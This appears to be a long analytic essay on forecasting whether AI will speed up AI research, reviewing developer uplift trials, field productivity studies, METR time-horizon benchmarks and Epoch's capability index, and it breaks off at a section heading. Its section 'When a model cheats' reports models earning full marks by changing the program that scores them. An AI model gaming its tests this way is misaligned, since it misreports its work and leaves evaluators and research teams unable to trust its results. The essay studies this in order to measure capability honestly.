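The developers predicted before starting that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outsiders' predictions were less accurate, even though they were offered payment for accuracy. The 34 economists predicted a 39% cut, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted a 38% cut.

The developers' forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times, both with and without AI. They could tell long jobs from short ones but were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking output, which may explain the mistake. Some of them said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have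 assumed that it also took less time.

A 20% cut in time means working 1.25 times as fast, so the developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. That factor is a weak basis for correcting other self-reports, because it comes from 16 people using tools that are now old, and nobody knows whether it holds for people who direct autonomous agents. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast with AI, and dividing by 1.5 would reduce that to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any subgroup in the survey, which METR thinks may be because they knew developers had overstated their speed in the earlier study. If so, self-reports depend partly on what respondents have read.

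A trend in self-reports may be more informative than their level. The same respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If they exaggerated both figures by the same factor, the true multiplier still grew by about half in a year. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory, and people impressed by today's tools may remember last year's as worse than they were.

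### How selection undermined the follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported results from more than 800 tasks in February 2026. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). These reductions correspond to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include zero change.

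METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would have kept them from using AI on half of their tasks. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

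A trial understates the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI shortens seven of them to 1.8 hours each and the other three to half an hour each. All ten tasks take 20 hours without AI and 14.1 hours with it, a speedup of 1.42x. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI shortens most out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 12.6 hours with it, and the trial measures a speedup of 1.11x.

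The bias grows as AI improves, because more people and more tasks drop out. A trial of this kind could show a flat effect for years while the true effect climbed. The bias had probably begun in the first trial. A participant recalled in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* withholding important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to cite the slowdown even three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

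METR believes that developers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. Its proposed remedies include shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to do all their tasks with AI or all without it, which would stop developers from holding back individual tasks but would lead more of them to refuse to take part.

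### Newer trials, including one on machine-learning research

The trial closest to AI research tested only one step of it, reproducing published results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five people rerun the code of 20 papers from machine learning and the social sciences. Half of the 50 attempts, chosen at random, used an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long. With so few participants, the interval implied by the standard error is very rough, about 1.6x to 2.8x. The true gain was probably larger than the estimate, because five of the 25 attempts without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none of those with it did.

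In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, a person started the agent and it did all the work from there. This trial therefore differs considerably from METR's, where developers mostly worked alongside the AI on code they already knew well. Here the participants worked with other people's badly documented code, which gives an experienced researcher little advantage. The participants also co-wrote the paper on the trial, and nobody could check whether the reproduced results were correct, because the original papers' figures were the only reference.

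Reproduction is a small part of research. If it took up 10% of a researcher's time, doing it 2.11x as fast would make the whole job only about 1.06x as fast. The trial supports the claim that agents can take over routine steps of machine-learning work, but it did not test choosing experiments or interpreting surprising results.

Results from other fields vary widely. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared engineers working with and without an agent over two days at a robotics company. With the agent, they completed 3 of 12 tasks on the first day and 1 of 9 on the second, compared with 9 of 12 and 5 of 9 without AI. By the second day, the main difficulty for engineers using the agent had become explaining the task to it. By contrast, *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer-science students, found that those with an agent were productive on the initial task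 but understood the resulting code less well and had more trouble extending it. A trial that lasts one afternoon would record the early gain but miss the later difficulty, so short trials can overstate the effect of AI, just as selection can understate it.

### What field studies can attribute to AI

Field studies avoid the refusals because they don't withhold AI from anyone. They follow people at their normal work, but those people choose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

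The most detailed company study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose pull requests as the measure. A pull request is a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a shared project. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

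To estimate AI's share of that rise, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they adopted AI, then compared it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. If the target led everyone to split their work into smaller pieces and raised all counts by 10%, the comparison would remove that 10% because it appears in both groups. But if eager developers changed other habits in the same month they adopted AI, the comparison could not separate the effect of those habits from the effect of AI.

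On this comparison, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The main estimate for April 2026 is 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give averages of 1.14x and 1.18x, and the 1.18x estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. These methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a company-wide trend, which probably understates a gain that takes months to develop. A less strict version puts the gain at 1.99x after nine months of use. Estimates from the same records therefore range from a small effect to a doubling, depending on how much of the shared trend one attributes to AI.

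He and colleagues found little sign that developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience. A made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. This matters for forecasts because a gain from experience may level off once everyone has learned the tools, while a gain from better models could continue with each release.

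*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents, mainly Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, involving tens of thousands of engineers. It estimated that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted through the four months of the study. These engineers had already had AI autocomplete and chat for years, so the 24% is the gain from a newer kind of AI tool over older ones. It can't be compared directly with the results of METR's trials, where the alternative was no AI at all.

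### From code written to software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked output at each stage of software production, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows output after the adoption of all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

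| Output per developer | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues found no differences in activity before adoption. They also tested for false effects by applying the method to coding tools without AI. But a developer may install an agent because a busy project is about to begin, and matching on past activity can't fully rule this out. The decline from one row to the next is harder to explain by a busy project, which should raise releases as well as lines of code.

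The main reason for the decline is that once code is written, people still have to check it, combine it with other changes and decide that the product is ready. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The firm coped by reducing the share of pull requests that received any human review from 89% to 68%, and automated reviews took over much of the work. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, but that measure misses defects that take longer to surface.

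Some of the lost output never had much value. AI can write long code where short code would do, and people who can build things easily build more things that nobody needs. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four large marketplaces, but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. They could not tell whether the new apps were poor or users were slow to find them. The number of releases may also understate output, since a release can contain more improvements than it used to.

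Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, so extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, this elasticity implies an overall speedup of about 2.0x, close to the 1.8x given by Amdahl's law.

The estimate fits poorly with Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. To explain that rise at an elasticity of 0.25, Kwa's model would require each hour of coding to produce roughly 270 times as much as before. More plausibly, Anthropic's researchers can substitute code for other work more easily than ordinary developers can, or some of the added code is padding.

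### Why ordinary software firms are a poor guide to a frontier laboratory

Staff at a leading AI company can use models months before anyone else, so a study of public tools covers tools that those staff may have had months earlier. They can also use far more AI. The average developer at He and colleagues' company, which set no spending limits, used $856 worth of Claude Code in April 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a report in Fortune that the heaviest user at Meta, which develops its own models, used 281 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) in 30 days. That use could have cost more than $1.4 million at the price of a leading model.

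The type of code written at frontier laboratories also differs from that in the field studies. He et al. found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could not be distinguished from zero. Much research code is new and may be thrown away after one experiment, so it needs less review than a product with paying customers. For all these reasons, uplift at a frontier laboratory is probably higher than in the field studies.

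AI may speed up research less than the uplift in developers' output suggests, because experiments have to wait for hardware. Counts of pull requests and app releases don't measure this delay. Research could therefore speed up only modestly despite a large gain at an ordinary firm, or speed up a lot despite a small gain in work on old commercial code.

### Which results should move a forecast

The most informative study would randomly assign AI to researchers at a frontier laboratory, on complete research projects, with the models they currently use. It would also need to prevent participants from holding back tasks. Suppose a forecaster expects such a study to find an uplift of 3.5x if the pace of algorithmic research is going to double, and 1.75x if it isn't. The 3.5x figure is the uplift needed for a doubling under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

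If the study finds 3.5x with an interval from 1.75x to 7x, the likelihood ratio is about 7, and a forecast of 20% rises to 63%. If the interval runs from 0.9x to 14x, the likelihood ratio is only 1.6 for the same central estimate, and the forecast rises to 29%. These calculations assume that the study is unbiased and that the forecaster's two expectations are exactly right. Doubts about these assumptions should bring the ratios closer to 1.

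A reasonable rule for a doubling forecast follows from this.

| Result | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Researchers at a frontier laboratory, current models, whole projects: uplift of at least 3x, with the lower end of the interval above 2x | Raise: ratio of about 3, so 20% becomes 43% |
| The same population and models, with selection under control: upper end of the interval below 1.5x | Lower: ratio of about 1/3, so 20% becomes 8% |
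| Machine-learning researchers outside the laboratories, on projects of several days: uplift above 3x, with the lower end above 2x | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.5, so 20% becomes 27% |
| Ordinary firms, open-source developers or students: more code or pull requests, or a slowdown with older tools | Leave alone |

The ratios are judgements. The second row applies only to deadlines within about a year, because a new model could overturn a low result. At ordinary firms, releases and defects deserve more attention than pull requests. If releases began to grow as fast as commits, with no rise in defects, that would suggest AI had started to remove the human bottlenecks in the later stages.

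Such studies are slow compared with the deadlines of many forecasts. METR's second trial began in August 2025 and produced its report in February 2026, and Anthropic released three new leading models in that time. At the firm with the productivity target, developers needed about nine months of use to approach a doubling, and the paper appeared in July 2026, more than a year after the target. If a deadline is less than six months away, a trial of that size that hasn't started will almost certainly produce results too late, so the lack of results is no reason to lower the forecast.

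Smaller trials can be faster. The 50 reproduction attempts, limited to three hours each, took at most 150 hours of participants' time. A laboratory could repeat a test of that size for every new model, although the test would measure only a narrow part of research.

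## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Testing an AI system on its own is much quicker than running a trial with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measuring one new model typically takes at least one to two weeks. But these tests measure what AI can do without people, so forecasters have to infer how much the AI helps a research team.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

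A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are. The model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its success rate to task length. One way to write such a curve is

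success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half.

An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, h, divided by 4^(1/k). If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. If k is 0.5, a model with the same 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 1 hour.

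The curve is shallow because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An 80% horizon of four hours therefore doesn't mean that the model has an 80% chance of succeeding on each four-hour task.

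METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates, so a forecaster can use either to estimate growth. The hours themselves are harder to interpret because METR's contractors come to each task without background knowledge. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, and someone who knows the project may be much faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's blog, cites an estimate that they could be up to ten times faster.

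### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The new estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes. The last two columns of the table below extend each trend from that estimate.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
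|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 93 hours |

A model with a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would be far ahead of the oldest trend and well behind the newest, so two forecasters who both say they assumed "the trend" could disagree about whether the result was good news. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On the older set, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) took up a sizable share of compute spending.

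In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative.

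The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence than it seems, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 over two and a half months gives about 7 hours if the time horizon doubles every 196 days and about 9.7 hours if it doubles every 89 days. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 12 hours is only about 1.35 times as likely on the faster trend as on the slower one. The likelihood ratio should be even closer to 1 for a forecast of research speedup, which depends on much besides the time horizon.

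METR's method treats the time people take on each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis from 29 November, allowed for errors in those times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

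The growth rate of horizons is more robust than their level, because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every model's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that increases with task length would change the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. An error in level also affects any forecast that depends on when AI reaches a fixed horizon, such as a month. With a doubling time of four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date by about five months.

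### The update of November 2026

METR revised the measure again on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on capabilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

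Two of the new tests concerned judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results fit the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

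The evaluation-design result is still hard to convert into a forecast. METR's researchers design evaluations professionally, and a score of zero means little without knowing how many other people's proposals would have satisfied them. The score could also stay at zero while models got considerably better at designing evaluations, then rise suddenly once some of their designs became useful.

Kinniment and colleagues also say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One likely reason is the labor involved. Timing three people on a month-long task takes three person-months of skilled work, and open-ended results also need expert judges. Even in the older set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

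### Tests closer to real research

Some of the hardest tasks in the older horizon measurements come from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning optimisation problems. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay from 2025, notes that most human experts can make progress on one of these problems in eight hours. Models get a clear goal and an automatically calculated score. Researchers rarely start with either, so RE-Bench is better evidence of how well models can engineer and experiment than of how well they can decide what to work on.

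The NanoGPT speedrun has a longer history of human results for comparison. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight specialised chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, a researcher at METR classified every record by the depth and origin of its main idea.

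Most of the gain came from fairly simple ideas. Shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a newly released software library, made training about 21 times as fast. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. When the changes are grouped by origin, imported techniques contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ones 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6, which multiply to roughly the same total.

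On a logarithmic scale, shallow and moderate ideas account for nearly 90% of the progress, so an AI system with no talent for deep ideas could in principle have produced most of it. But such a system would get less far alone than that share suggests, because many of the shallow steps consisted of importing techniques that other people had worked hard to invent. The share also leaves out the value of deep ideas outside the contest. Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

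Easy ideas also seem to be getting scarcer. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was a new invention, compared with a third of the later records. If frontier research follows the same pattern, an AI system that can only apply known techniques will contribute less as its developers use them up.

Four records each credit an AI agent and a person. All four agents were specialised systems built for research and optimisation. One of them, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but considered them similar to recent human ones. Four cases are weak evidence either way, because if one in five human records were deep, four chosen at random would include no deep ones about 41% of the time. METR also didn't know how many attempts had failed, how much compute the agents had used, or how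 closely people had directed them.

A controlled version, which gives the agent a fixed starting point and budget, can answer some of these questions. METR included a "budget" speedrun among five tasks when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September 2026. METR had ten business days of access to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research (METR, 2026).

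Scores rose much more steeply on Anthropic's own training-code task, in which a model has to speed up code for training a language model. Anthropic's models achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026, so the score doubled roughly every 2.7 months. But code that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient at the start, and a company that spends large sums on training has already removed most of the waste from its main programs. The result is therefore good evidence that AI has improved at optimising code, but a weak basis for predicting how much faster the company's next model will train.

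*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) came closest to testing a whole project. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers, so the model couldn't have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged both results and rejected them.

The design avoids two weaknesses of the speedrun, because the answers weren't public and experts on the question judged the work as research. But the study covered only two projects, and experts would reject both a quarter of the time even if they accepted half of all such results. The study supports the claim that engineering was no longer the main obstacle for these agents, but it can't establish how often their research is good enough.

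### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test saturates when models can do nearly every task in it. METR's older set reached that stage in 2026, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Suppose a set's ten longest tasks each take 16 hours and k is 1. A model that completes six of them has an implied 50% horizon of 24 hours, while seven successes imply 37 hours and eight imply 64, so two more successes nearly triple the estimate. If k were 0.5, eight successes would imply 256 hours, so the estimate also depends on the slope of the curve beyond the longest tasks.

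*How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about the previous set of tasks, only 14 of which were in the range that determined the leading models' horizons. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering tasks, which developers also target for commercial reasons. Training a model on many similar problems could raise its measured horizon by several hours without improving it as much at other work.

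Once a model has solved every task on a test, a better model can't score higher, so a flat score on a saturated test is no reason to lower a forecast.

### When a model cheats

Models sometimes get full marks without doing the task, for example by changing the program that scores them. METR searches its runs for this automatically and by hand. Several people review the suspicious runs and then have to decide how to count them.

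For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheated runs as successes instead of failures raised the estimated horizon from 11 hours to more than 270. That is at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Treating a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but treating it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task without cheating if it had found no shortcut.

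For a forecast of research speedup, the lower figure is usually the better guide. A research team that can't trust a result has to check it, and checking uses the human time that AI was supposed to save. The higher figure could become relevant if developers stopped the cheating without reducing capability. Usable capability could then jump between two models even though the underlying capability had barely changed.

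### Why gradable tasks overstate research ability

Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can score, and these differ from research in ways that favour AI. METR rated how "messy" its original tasks were on a 16-point scale, counting features such as unclear goals. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the harder tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on the messier tasks, and METR later found that they also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests were used.

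Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that AI reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes the essay's own correction for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison also mixes ways of measuring task length, because METR times outsiders who start without context.

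A constant gap between real tasks and benchmark tasks would matter little for a forecast of change. If real tasks were always 30 times as hard as benchmark tasks of the same length, time horizons on both would still double at the same rate. A widening gap would be more serious, because forecasters would be extrapolating growth that research teams don't experience. The essay argues that the gap widened at OpenAI between June and October 2026, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also reports that success on its two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

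### Speeding up research without being able to do it

*AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* challenges any use of such tests. It concedes that models lack research taste and are hard to train for it, because evidence that an idea was good arrives late. But researchers spend much of their time on other work, such as turning instructions into code, running experiments, looking for bugs and noticing odd results. Companies can train models for each of these jobs, and shorter feedback loops would speed up research even if AI never completed a project alone.

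The argument holds up well for moderate speedups. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, doubling the pace of algorithmic research takes an uplift of about 3.5x. Under Amdahl's law, people could still do up to 29% of the original work if AI did the rest almost instantly, which would leave considerable room for human judgement. Recent evidence also fits the argument. METR's staff rejected every AI-designed evaluation in the same month that Newsroom America described METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The evaluation test covered public models and the Anthropic review included unreleased ones, but their judgement seems unlikely to differ much.

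The argument fails for larger speedups. Speeding up algorithmic research eightfold, with compute held constant, requires an uplift of about 44x on the same exponent. People could then do only about 2% of the original work, and AI would have to choose, interpret and plan experiments almost entirely alone. Letting AI's output substitute for human judgement would relax that limit, but only if running many more experiments can make up for choosing them badly.

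If success on month-long research projects would raise a forecast that AI will double research speed, failure must lower it, though only slightly when the forecast depends mainly on AI assistance.

### Thresholds for changing a forecast

Forecasters should write down the trend they assume before a new result appears, because a result they already expected carries almost no information. Someone who extends the 131-day doubling time forward from Opus 4.5 should expect a time horizon of about 37 hours in late November 2026 and 74 hours in early April 2027. A new estimate should change the forecast only if its confidence interval excludes the expected value and the test includes enough longer tasks and counts cheated runs as failures.

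Tests on open-ended projects deserve more weight than time horizons. A useful test would repeat the design of Kirgis and colleagues with at least 20 unpublished questions and reviewers who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. If the reviewers accept at most one of 20 results, the true acceptance rate is probably low, because a rate of 25% would produce that outcome only about 2% of the time.

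The thresholds below are for a forecast that the pace of research will double. The ratio for month-long projects lies between the two ratios implied by METR's pilot survey. The others are judgements on the same scale.

| Result | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Reviewers accept at least 10 of 20 AI-run projects that would each take a person a month | Raise: ratio of about 2, so 20% becomes 33% |
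| The same result on projects of about a week | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.5, so 20% becomes 27% |
| A general-purpose agent starts from the latest speedrun record, has a published budget, and matches a year of human progress, including a deep idea that also works in larger models | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.5 |
| The whole confidence interval for a new time horizon lies above the assumed trend | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.3, so 20% becomes 25% |
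| The whole interval lies below the assumed trend for the best available model | Lower slightly: ratio of about 0.75, so 20% becomes 16% |
| Reviewers accept at most 1 of 20 week-long projects in late 2027, using the best available models | Lower slightly: ratio of about 0.7, so 20% becomes 15% |
| A horizon on trend, a record or flat score on a saturated test, a higher score on the training-code task, or a gain that depends on counting cheated runs as successes | Leave alone |

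For forecasts of an eightfold speedup, results on whole projects should have larger ratios, whether they raise or lower the forecast, because AI can't reach that pace by assisting people.

A missing measurement should not change the forecast either. In May 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it attributes such gaps to limited capacity. It publishes an estimate only when the model is public and METR is confident in the result, so estimates for the models that are hardest to measure may appear late or never.

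## The pace of model progress and the inputs behind it

METR bases its time horizons on a few hundred tasks, most of them in software, and measures only some of the leading models. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, combines many benchmarks and covers models from more than twenty developers. Its slope is the best public measure of how fast finished models improve, but it can't show whether AI caused the improvement.

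### How the index puts models on one scale

The ECI assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and estimates both together. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model ranks as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark ranks as difficult if capable models do badly on it. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test. For example, if models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, A and C can be compared through B's results.

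Statistical models of this kind usually have the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Take an invented benchmark with b = 150 and a = 0.1. A model at 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 73%, one at 170 scores 88%, and one at 180 scores 95%. Capability rises by ten points each time, while the benchmark score rises by less and less. The index can therefore keep climbing in a straight line after individual benchmarks have flattened, as long as it includes some harder ones.

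The index's zero point and units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 160 is therefore not "14% better" than 140, but the ratio of two slopes is meaningful. If the best score was rising by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, models are improving twice as fast on this scale. In the formula above, equal differences in score are equal changes in the log-odds of success on a given question, but not necessarily in usefulness or in the research effort behind them.

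### The faster trend since 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* examined 149 models released over four years, 17 of which had set a record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

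The evidence for a break was good but not overwhelming. The records were about 5.7 times as probable under the broken line as under a single straight one. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the broken line outperformed the straight line in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on the criterion. The 90% interval was 1.3x to 3.1x for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

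That second interval ends just before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The mismatch may come from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. Such lines can't include a sudden jump, so a jump in September would pull the estimated break earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Across three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics), it found a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast.

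A fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, shows no speedup. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained for. The test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect. Still, the three measures that do show a speedup all depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. The ECI may therefore overstate how much faster models have improved at work such as choosing experiments.

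Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The table compares some of the records with the reasoning-model trend. The last two scores are from November, after Epoch changed its scoring method.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
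| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

The records stayed close to a straight line for almost two years. The last two rows are the first sign of a departure from it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) called the Fable 5.2 result notable but "just one data point" in *The Epoch Brief*.

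### How long a change takes to show

A forecaster can work out in advance how soon a faster pace would become visible. Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline is exactly 15 points a year and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. If a change has to exceed two standard errors to count, it has to reach 4.2 points. At a pace of 2x, scores gain 15 extra points a year, and they take 3.4 months to gain 4.2. In general,

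months needed = 3.4 / (speedup − 1).

| True pace | Months until it stands out |
|---|---|
| 1.3x | 11 |
| 1.5x | 7 |
| 2x | 3.4 |
| 3x | 1.7 |

These times are optimistic because models differ from one another for reasons unrelated to the overall pace, and nobody knows the baseline exactly. Epoch AI allowed for both when it calculated a 90% range for the next record, which was 164.5 to 174.1 for a model released on 12 November 2026. That range corresponds to a standard error of about 2.9 points. With that error, it takes nearly five months to distinguish a 2x pace from the baseline and more than fifteen to distinguish a 1.3x pace. If the pace doubles today, a forecast with three months left will usually reach its deadline before the index can show the change.

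Repeated checking also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the pace never changes, a single record has about a 2.5% chance of landing more than two standard errors above the trend. There were 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026, and the chance that at least one would land that high without any speedup is about 28% if their errors are independent.

### What can fake or hide a change

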